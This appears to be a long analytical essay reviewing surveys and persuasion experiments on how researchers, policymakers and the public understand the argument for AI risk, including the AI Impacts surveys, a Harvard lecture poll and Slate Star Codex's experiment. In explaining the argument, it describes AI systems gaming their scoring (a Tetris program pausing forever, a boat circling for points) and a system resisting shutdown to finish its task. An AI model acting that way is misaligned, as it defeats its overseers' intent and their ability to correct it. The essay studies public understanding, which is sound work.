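Respondents who knew AI safety terms were more worried about control. Among those who knew scalable oversight fairly well or well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% expected AI to remain a tool without goals, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

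Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with its premises. If so, explaining the research should change minds. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated is weak (−0.23), so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

These groups are also small. About 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, and 15% of 25 is roughly four people. The seven safety researchers' average of 1.29 means that none of them agreed, so if all seven were among the 25, they lowered the percentage. Without them it would be four out of 18, or 22%. The gap between 22% and 41% is still considerable, so the safety researchers probably don't explain all of it, but two or three different answers would change it a great deal.

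Worry could also make researchers more familiar with the argument. Those who find it alarming have a reason to read more and will pick up the terms, while those who find it weak will stop reading. People also tend to learn terms such as "scalable oversight" from colleagues who already take the risk seriously, and may adopt their opinion along with the terms.

The low response rate could have produced the same pattern. Field warns that sceptics may have been less inclined to answer. If sceptics who knew the literature were tired of the subject and didn't respond, most of the sceptics who did respond would be people who had never heard of the literature, and scepticism would look like a result of ignorance.

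A much larger survey, which AI Impacts ran in 2023, gives another reason for doubt. It asked researchers how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who had thought about it little or very little were not dismissing the risk. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, reports in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that this group gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, the same as the whole sample. Researchers who had thought about the subject more tended to give higher numbers.

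### Four readings

Field's study included a small experiment, which can separate cause from effect better than a correlation can. He randomly assigned each participant one of four texts and asked how much they agreed with the nine statements before and after reading it.

| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, *Myths and Moonshine* | The fears about misaligned objectives, from the author of a leading AI textbook |
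| Bill Joy, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* | A well-known warning that is mostly about other technologies |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | A vivid account of rapid AI progress in the near future |
| Will Knight, an article in *Wired* | A way to block malicious use of AI, with no mention of AGI or extinction (the control text) |

Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and no text clearly raised concern more than the others. Readers rated Russell's text the most plausible and convincing.

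Field suggests that the experts' worldviews resist change and that some of them may be defensive. A simpler explanation is that the experiment was too small. Only 87 participants continued past the reading, about 22 per text. With groups of that size, comparing ratings after reading would reliably detect a difference between two texts only if it were roughly a full point on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading helps somewhat, but one short text seldom moves a professional that far.

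The experiment measured acceptance and concern, but not whether readers understood the text. A reader who fully understood Russell and disagreed would look the same in the data as one who skimmed. In the written comments, several readers objected to forecasting AI progress by extending a line on a graph, which is a fair criticism but has no bearing on whether objectives leave things out.

### What researchers say when they see the argument

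Most researchers who are shown a summary of the argument accept that it identifies a real problem. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in one of six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded, 15% of those it contacted. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording of a set of questions based on a 2014 essay by Russell.

Russell begins the summary by saying that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but a system's ability to make high-quality decisions. A decision's quality is its expected score on the system's utility function, a numerical form of its objective. Russell identifies two difficulties. The function may not match human values, which are hard to define, and any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

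The last part concerns omitted variables. Russell claims that when an objective depends on only *k* of a situation's *n* variables, a system optimising it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, which is very bad if people care about one of them. In the delivery example, *n* is 2 (delivery time and drivers' hours), *k* is 1 (delivery time), and the better planner raises drivers' hours to 14. Russell compares this to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

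The researchers then answered three questions.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does this argument point at an important problem? (1,322 answers) | Not a real problem 5%; not an important one 9%; moderately important 32%; very important 41%; among the most important in the field 13% |
| How valuable is it to work on this today, compared with other problems in AI? (1,321 answers) | Much more 9%; more 22%; equally 39%; less 22%; much less 8% |
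| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? (1,274 answers) | Much harder 21%; harder 36%; equally hard 30%; easier 10%; much easier 3% |

Of the researchers surveyed, 86% considered the problem at least moderately important, and 57% considered it harder than other problems in AI. This is good evidence that most researchers don't dismiss the argument as science fiction. But the survey can't show whether they already knew the argument, because it presented the argument to them, or whether they understood it, because no question had a wrong answer.

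The answers also measure a weak form of acceptance. A respondent could call the problem important because recommendation systems already neglect what users care about, and still think it absurd that a program would try to preserve itself. The summary covers the second, third and fourth steps together, so a single answer can't show which steps a person accepts. Three of the five options for importance were forms of yes, and respondents saw no counterargument. Both probably raised the result.

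Among researchers, 31% considered the problem more valuable to work on now than other problems, and 30% considered it less valuable. Some readers who accept the argument find this baffling. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "crazy" not to rank the problem among the most important in the field. But a reply there quotes the maxim that a problem is important only if there is a reasonable way to attack it. A researcher who follows that maxim could understand and accept the argument but still prefer to work on something else.

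Another part of the survey separates the steps of the argument a little better. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 650 respondents estimated how likely some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking action to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent put below an even chance. Like the philosophers in the dispute over instrumental subgoals, the researchers were surer about surprising solutions than about power-seeking. However, a surprising solution can be harmless, such as an elegant proof.

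The survey also asked 671 of the researchers how far people's concerns about future AI come from misunderstanding AI research. Nearly 55% said that they do to a large extent or almost entirely. This is compatible with the researchers' own concern about Russell's problem, because they may think the public fears conscious robots rather than badly chosen objectives. These answers are only opinions, though, and nobody tested whether the researchers know what the public believes.

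### Criticism of the surveys

Some researchers consider the design of the AI Impacts surveys alarmist. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI, says he declined to take part after reading the questions. He objects that many of them are written from the point of view of people who expect disaster, and that some require respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey's questions about extinction don't specify how it would happen. Others point to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

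Van Erven's complaint applies to the questions about extinction, though not to the Russell questions, which describe a mechanism in some detail. The extinction results lend it some support. AI Impacts asked one random group for the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or a similar loss of power. It asked another group for the probability that "human inability to control" advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second scenario is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median was 5% for the general question and 10% for the specific one, and the averages were 16.2% and 19.4%. Mentioning loss of control seems to have made respondents think disaster more likely.

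Grace's strongest replies concern who took part. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the effects of machines smarter than humans, which limits how many can have been safety researchers. On funding, she argues that much of the money went on paying respondents in order to reduce bias, which would be a strange thing to do while trying to introduce it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the paper by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, adds that most groups responded at similar rates.

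Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face suspected that busy senior people would ignore the AI Impacts survey. She was partly right, since authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. But 59% of those who did respond gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents, so their lower response rate made little difference on that question. Mitchell also objected that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, and a high response rate doesn't correct for that omission.

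Grace has a weaker answer to Dietterich's complaint that respondents weren't carefully analysing risk. She accepts that the forecasts aren't reliable and defends them as evidence of what researchers believe. The wording effects support both of them. In 2023, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for the same chance in every *occupation* was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. It also warns that researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential may be overrepresented, which would be the opposite of the bias the critics suspect.

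AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% of the people contacted responded, and the median probability of extinction or a similar loss of power was 10%, double the figure for 2023. The average rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Because people tend to give round numbers, a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. The authors think employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey recruits.

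### Objections that researchers raise

An objection often reveals more about a person's understanding than a rating does. According to Field, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers in March 2022 and asked them to respond to the standard arguments for existential risk. Gates found that the researchers preferred technical material that was not too philosophical and was written by other machine-learning researchers.

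Field derived his nine statements from 42 of these interviews by using Claude, a language model, to extract the main objections and then rewording the most common ones. The statements are therefore a rough, second-hand list of what researchers said when they heard the argument: AGI is too far off, current methods won't lead to it, AI will be a tool without goals, people can turn it off, and safety work wastes time. Field doesn't report how many interviewees raised each objection, and Claude may have oversimplified some of them.

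Laypeople give many of the same reasons. In Rethink Priorities' survey, members of the public who rejected the extinction statement often wrote that today's AI is too weak, and some wrote that people can switch it off. Expertise therefore doesn't seem to produce an entirely different set of objections, though it may produce better versions of them. A five-point agreement scale can't distinguish someone who agrees by reflex that "we can turn it off" from someone who has considered why a system might resist and has a design that prevents it.

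*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects published objections, including some of the better versions. The computer scientist Michael Littman compares work on AGI safety to designing airbags before anyone has thought of a car. He argues that safety measures depend on how a machine works, and that nobody knows how AGI will work. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expects systems to fail in limited ways before they fail catastrophically, and expects people to learn from the early failures.

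Shah's view directly challenges the fifth step, and anyone who holds that view for his reasons must understand the argument. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how a future system might fail, so preparing for the worst case is prudent. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that Shah is wrong. They sort objections by the type of mistaken thinking they see in each, which assumes that every objection is mistaken, so their collection is much more useful for finding objections than for judging them.

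Littman's objection has weakened more than Shah's. Researchers can now study agents that carry out long tasks and exploit the programs that score them, so they no longer have to design safety measures for a machine nobody can describe. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, in which 22% think AGI already exists and another 24% expect it within two years. The sample is small and the poll defines AGI less strictly than Field does, but the share of researchers who think AGI is too far away to worry about is probably now below the 42% in Field's survey.

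The short written answers in Field's survey also vary in quality. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the belief that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in films. The argument does not assume this. Another named the belief that people can simply turn AI off. A third wrote that language models have no "intrinsic motivations or objectives", but the argument's first step requires only that developers train models to achieve objectives, which they do.

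### What researchers worry about

Like the public, researchers worry most about what people will do with AI. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of these researchers, 86% thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern. 79% said the same of manipulation of public opinion, as did 73% each for dangerous groups making powerful tools and rulers using AI to control their populations. Most respondents in the Cybernews poll also saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society.

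Even researchers who are very worried about AI may be worried about something other than a badly chosen objective. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Their most frequent concerns were that power would become concentrated and that progress would speed up out of public view. Both could happen even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want.

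The wording of expert surveys can also blur the argument. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated risks over several rounds and saw summaries of one another's comments. One of the risks was "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The words "its own" suggest a machine that chooses its goals, as the invented assistant Corion did. One expert commented that there is "no unified theory" of how goals emerge in AI systems. Another warned that misalignment could cause billions in losses without any catastrophe, which is much closer to the delivery planner.

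### Experts and the public on the same scenarios

Experts rate AI as less risky than the public does when both rate scenarios from the same list. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short descriptions of things AI might do or cause, scoring each for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value.

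The experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and felt more positive about them. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit in their overall judgements. The two groups broadly agreed about AI that diagnoses illnesses and about criminal use of AI, but differed more over AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions.

The experts' lower ratings of risk can be consistent with the high probabilities of extinction in the AI Impacts surveys. The 71 scenarios include job creation, innovation and medical diagnosis, and a researcher can be unworried about most of these and still put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%. The samples also differ. The experts' results for any single scenario are rough, because each scenario had only about 25 expert ratings, compared with about 235 from the public.

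Likelihood ratings measure acceptance and the other ratings measure attitudes, so none of them shows which group understands the argument better. For example, someone who understands the argument well might rate the scenario in which AI considers humans a threat as unlikely, because software has no such attitude.

Earlier research that Brauner and colleagues review is also mixed on whether people who know more worry more. In one study, people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. In another, which compared computer science students with the general public, more education seemed to go with more trust and less perceived risk. Different kinds of knowledge may have different effects, and someone can know how to build a classifier without having considered what its objective omits.

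### Policymakers

Field and AI Impacts surveyed researchers, so their results don't show how well legislators, officials and their staff understand the argument. Policymakers' public statements are weak evidence of this. A senator who warns that AI could escape human control may have followed all five steps of the argument, or may be reading an adviser's words. One who dismisses the idea may have found a flaw in it, or may be defending an employer in her state. Votes and signatures on open letters are also weak evidence, because they show a position but not the reasoning behind it.

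An advocacy group's count of the lawmakers it has persuaded would be hard to interpret for other reasons. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who refuse. A demand effect is also likely, since it is easy to agree with a visitor. To learn what a briefing taught lawmakers, someone outside the group would have to test them before and after it, and compare them with a control group of lawmakers still waiting to be briefed.

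Policymakers may have one advantage over the public, because they write rules and targets and regularly see people meet the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. That experience could make the early steps of the argument easy for them to grasp. It could also lead them to look for someone to punish, as a tax authority does when it finds people using a loophole, even when the fault is in the objective.

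A test for policymakers could therefore ask them to choose a remedy. In one invented case, a welfare office uses a program to minimise the money it loses to fraud, and the program starts cutting off people who are entitled to benefits. The table lists four proposals and the effect of each.

| Proposal | Effect |
|---|---|
| Tougher penalties for misusing government software | None, because nobody misused it |
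| A more capable program with the same objective | It may cut off even more people, because wrongful refusals still cost it nothing |
| A rule that the program must not be conscious | None, because consciousness played no part |
| Adding wrongful refusals to the objective, with regular checks for other omissions | It addresses the cause, although the checks may miss something |

An official has understood the first three steps if they choose the last proposal and can explain why the second might make things worse. To test the other two steps, one could ask what would change if the program also controlled the office's records and could delay an audit.

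## What happens when people read or hear an argument for AI risk?

Most people who read or hear an argument for AI risk give the same estimate of the danger afterwards as before. Those who change their estimate raise it more often than they lower it, and the average change is small. Researchers mostly don't know whether these people understood the argument. Only one of the studies below made participants restate it, and its participants hardly changed their minds.

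Bloggers and campaigners did much of this research. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, ran the earliest experiment and described it in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016). The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants the public to know more about threats to human survival, tested news articles and videos. Noah Wilson, who hopes to build a mass movement for AI safety, tested texts that take about three minutes to read. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes a poll on ten short arguments.

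In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used news headlines, while Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had people choose between campaign messages in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a public lecture. In the longest study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had forecasters and experts debate for eight weeks.

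| Study | Year | People | Material | Control group | Outcome | Follow-up | Comprehension test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 2016 | Over 3,000 blog readers | One of four essays | Essay on another subject | Concern up 0.5 on a 10-point scale | After a month | No |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 2023 | 500 US and Dutch adults | Article or video | None | Acceptance: mean risk of extinction 13.5% to 20.3% | None | No |
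| Rosenberg and colleagues | 2023 | 22 forecasters and experts | Eight weeks of debate | None | Acceptance: medians 0.10% to 0.12% and 25% to 20% | Surveys on the arguments | Summaries of each other's views |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | 500 Americans | One short argument | Text about music | Acceptance: 20% up, 15% down | None | No, self-report only |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 2024 | 10,800 US and UK adults | Five headlines | No headlines | Acceptance: small rise | None | No |
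| Wilson | 2025 | 100 Americans | Three-minute text | None | Concern: 79% said it had grown | None | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 2025 | 1,063 Americans | 18 short messages | None | Preference: existential risk last of six themes | None | No |
| Kestin and Soares | 2026 | 89 people at a lecture | Talk and discussion | None | Acceptance: mean risk 50.5% to 56.9% | None | No |

### One argument, two estimates

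AI Impacts first asked people how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or lose much of its power. Each person then read one of eleven short texts, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their probability, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average probability rose by about 1.3%, presumably meaning percentage points.

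The difference between 20% and 15% could easily be luck. Out of 500 people, about 100 went up and 75 went down. If the texts had no effect and each of these 175 people was equally likely to go either way, one would expect 87.5 to go up, with a standard deviation of about 6.6. The actual number is 12.5 higher, or 1.9 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. This is only a rough test, because it uses rounded percentages and ignores how far each person moved.

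One of the eleven texts was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, but it ranked third from last by the share of people who raised their probability estimate.

Katja Grace, who wrote up the poll, took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. A kinder interpretation is that people answered a different question from the one she had in mind. A reader could easily believe that AI will make a lot of music, and so find the text convincing, without seeing any threat in it. The low rank on probability is consistent with this interpretation. Either way, a rating of "compelling" is poor evidence that a reader has followed an argument for risk.

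Answering yes to "Do you understand this argument?" doesn't show whether a reader noticed that the music text gave no reason to fear for humanity. Some other answers are hard to interpret. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate of the probability of disaster from 26% to 0%.

### Sliders, buttons and counterarguments

Some of the changes in the AI Impacts poll came from how people entered their answers. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People who used the slider changed their answers most often, both up and down, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. Someone who set the slider at 22% and later at 25% would count as persuaded, even if she was trying to repeat her first answer.

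The format also affected the answers people gave before reading anything, with those who used buttons choosing much lower probabilities. Nathan Young, who worked on the poll with Grace, thinks the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. If he is right, the list of ranges at the Harvard lecture may have had the opposite effect, since five of its seven ranges were above 20% and only one was below 5%. Comparing levels of belief in two studies therefore means little unless both used the same format.

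Counterarguments appeared to make a larger difference. In its first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people then lowered their probability, seven raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. In later rounds without counterarguments, more people raised their probability than lowered it. By the same rough test, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur by chance about once in 80 times, so the fall is less likely to be luck than the rise in the main round. But AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so something else that changed between rounds may explain the difference.

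People may have weighed the counterarguments and found them stronger. They may also have taken the list itself as a sign that the matter was in dispute, or given most weight to whatever they read last. A reader of the post suggested adding a reply to each counterargument to see whether the direction would change again. The Harvard lecture came close to this. The host raised objections, the speaker answered them, and the audience moved up.

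Most of the other studies showed people only one side of the debate. In ordinary life, people who are told that AI could end humanity will soon hear from someone who thinks that is nonsense, so one-sided studies probably overstate how much an argument changes opinion outside the study.

### Which arguments raised people's estimates

In the AI Impacts poll, the arguments called "human non-alignment", "catastrophic tools" and "speed" raised probabilities most. All three concern ordinary human processes getting out of control. Arguments about dangerous new agents came next. One of these, about competent agents whose goals conflict with ours, is the closest to the argument about objectives. Arguments about AI systems as black boxes, the size of AI's effects, and interactions between many AI systems did worse, and the argument from expert opinion came last.

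This order fits the opinion polls, in which more Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. But the order is very uncertain, because only about 45 of the 500 people read each of the eleven texts. On average, nine of those 45 would raise their answer and seven would lower it, so an argument could move several places if two or three people had answered differently.

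The argument from expert opinion may not have failed, even if it did not raise participants' estimates of the risk. The text said that experts gave a substantial probability, such as 5%, to human extinction. Before reading anything, participants gave an average of 24% and a median of 11%. A commenter guessed that people first state a higher probability than they believe and then shift towards the experts' figure. Someone who sincerely starts at 24% can also sensibly lower their estimate after learning that the experts say 5%. That person has understood the text, but a campaigner who wants the number to rise would record a failure.

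### A lecture at Harvard

In March 2026 about 180 people came to a lecture at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

Before and after the event, attendees chose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Kestin and Soares matched the before and after answers of 89 people. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. A split of 29 to 6 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

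| Familiarity with the subject before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The decrease in the last row comes from two of the ten experts. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been more influenced by the objections, such as the idea that language models learn from human writing and may therefore interpret human values better than earlier kinds of AI would. This is possible, but the other eight experts didn't change their answers.

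These people chose to attend a lecture with that title, and their views were unusual before it began. Their median answer was in the 40–60% range, whereas the median AI researcher in 2023 said 5%, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Other events on the subject attract similar audiences. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience at a Canadian debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat thought it did before the debate began. Results from such audiences are weak evidence of how a random group of voters would respond.

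People also had to answer on the assumption that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, so someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70% and still think disaster is unlikely.

There was no control group. People who changed their answers through carelessness should have moved up about as often as down, so carelessness can't explain the result. But politeness can, because everyone in the room knew which answer the speaker hoped for. The poll was anonymous, which reduces the pressure to please the speaker but doesn't remove it.

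The pattern by familiarity is inconclusive, because newcomers had the most to learn but also had the least settled opinions and may have been the most willing to go along with the speaker. Attendees also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, so someone who found the talk eye-opening may have decided that she had known little before.

Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and those who disliked the talk may have been more likely to leave early. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 people who answered the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

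Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years, and he was measuring the effect of his own talk. He and Kestin took their main questions from earlier surveys, and they list self-selection and social pressure among the study's limitations. People who raised their probability also tended to become more confident in it, but Soares and Kestin go beyond their data when they take this as a sign that beliefs had really changed. Newcomers gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Nobody asked participants to explain why a system would resist being switched off, and an hour with a persuasive speaker can make people more certain without enabling them to explain it.

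### Essays, videos and three-minute texts

Unlike the Harvard study, Alexander's 2016 experiment had a control group and a follow-up. He assigned Slate Star Codex readers one of five essays, chosen by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued for AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. People who read about AI risk ended up significantly more concerned than those who read the placebo, and the four AI risk essays had about the same effect.

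A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained. By one commenter's count, only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey took the second. Another commenter doubted that the effect was persuasion, because readers knew that someone they admired wanted to convince them, and it was easy to say "yeah I guess". Alexander had given only half of the sample a survey beforehand, so that the others would have no earlier answer to adjust, and the two halves had similar results. This is evidence against readers raising their number on purpose, but they may still have simply agreed with a writer they like.

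The experiment is unusual in asking about separate steps.

| Claim, rated for likelihood from 1 to 10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People will invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Human-level AI will become superintelligent within a year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity | 6.4 | 6.8 |
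| A hostile superintelligence would defeat humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The essays dealt with different steps. Alexander found little sign that each essay raised belief in the steps it explained more than in the others, although the data were noisy. He suggests that people who became more worried in general may have raised all their answers. If so, readers were responding more to the overall message than to the reasons.

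The fourth claim also misstates the argument about objectives, which does not require hostility. A reader who understood this might give "would turn hostile" a low rating, and the survey would count her as unconvinced.

Lyle Cantor, who wrote one of the essays, assumed that most readers would expect a clever machine to see that filling the world with paperclips is a stupid goal. He attributed that thought to the reader and then answered it. One reader, who had never expected a machine to think like a person, felt patronised and stopped reading there. Cantor could have found out how many of his readers held this belief by asking them a few questions beforehand.

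The Existential Risk Observatory reported larger effects. Alexia Georgiadis surveyed ten groups of 50 people for the study and showed each group one article or video. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose by 6.8 points, and videos raised it more than articles did. She also asked people to list the events most likely to cause extinction, and an average of 40% moved AI up their list or added it.

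When she counted the people whose awareness had risen, she grouped those who lowered their estimate with those who had not changed it. By that rule, the AI Impacts poll would have raised awareness in 20% of people, and the 15% who lowered their estimate would have been counted as unchanged. The rise of 6.8 points is more informative because it includes the falls. But without a control group, nobody can tell how much of that rise came from the alarming item.

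Wilson had 100 participants, 20 of them friends and relatives, each read one of four pieces. One piece explained how AI systems take goals literally. It described a program that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing, and a boat-racing program that drove in circles to collect points. It then introduced instrumental subgoals, using the example of a future system that resists being turned off "not because it wants to live" but to finish its task. The piece covers most of the argument about objectives in about three minutes.

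The explanation had the least effect of the four pieces. Its readers averaged 1.24 on Wilson's scale of change in concern, while readers of a story about people gradually losing control averaged 1.88. The differences between the four pieces were not statistically significant, so the explanation may have been as effective as the story.

Across all four texts, 79% of people said the reading had made them more concerned, and Wilson concludes that concern about AI is very easy to change. But he only asked people afterwards how the reading had affected them, and didn't measure their concern beforehand. Such a question is prone to a demand effect, where people give the answer they think the researcher wants, and answering "no effect" may feel like admitting they hadn't paid attention. When AI Impacts asked for a probability estimate before and after a short argument, only 20% of estimates went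 up. The two studies used different texts, and one asked about concern while the other asked about probability, but much of the gap probably comes from asking people to report their own change.

From talking to sceptical friends, Wilson has the impression that they fail to understand the risks more than they reject them. His experiment didn't test this, because he asked readers only about their concern and their support for regulation. He could have tested it by asking those who read the piece on literal goals to predict what another program would do.

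### Extinction and the harms of today

Some critics say warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and false information. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments in 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not tone.

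Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. An average rise of a quarter of a point is equivalent to one reader in four moving up by one point. Ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the rise in the third was not significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

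Only the second experiment showed any sign of distraction from present harms. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after the correction. The larger third experiment showed no such difference. In all groups, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

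These results are good evidence against the simple form of the complaint, that readers who hear about extinction stop believing bias is a problem. They are weaker evidence against the political form, that extinction risk takes newspaper space, research money and legislators' time away from harms such as bias. Participants rated each harm on its own scale and could rate all of them highly, whereas a parliamentary committee has limited time to divide among them.

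Hoes and Gilardi describe their results in terms of concern, but participants rated capability, likelihood and impact, so the ratings measure acceptance. The control group read nothing, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from reading any alarming news about AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would move people to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24 and last or second to last in most other groups.

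This method ranks messages well but can't show how persuasive any of them is, because one of the six themes has to come last even if all of them are persuasive or none is. Respondents also didn't sign or write anything. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, whose own surveys had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes. The paper recommends a campaign on jobs and children.

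Three messages are also a small sample for a theme. A single message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health. One or two badly written messages could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way.

The paper offers three psychological explanations for the result: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers they have never experienced. All three are plausible, but the test only compared themes and did not examine these explanations. It also took place before the attack on Hugging Face, which probably made loss of control easier to imagine.

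A message about losing one's job needs no explanation of objectives, so it has an advantage when each message is a single sentence. The results of the three studies that compared materials are consistent with this. AI Impacts' participants responded most to the argument about human processes getting out of hand, Wilson's responded least to the text on literal goals, and Trippenbach's preferred messages about jobs and children. Each result is weak evidence on its own, and none of the studies checked whether participants had understood the less popular argument.

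### Eight weeks of debate

Three minutes or an hour may be too short to consider a complicated argument. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gave people far more time. In 2022 it had run a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and neither group persuaded the other much. Critics, including Alexander, replied that many participants had probably barely encountered the arguments before.

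To test that explanation, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read, wrote forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median sceptic spent 80, which is 1,600 times as long as Wilson's readers spent.

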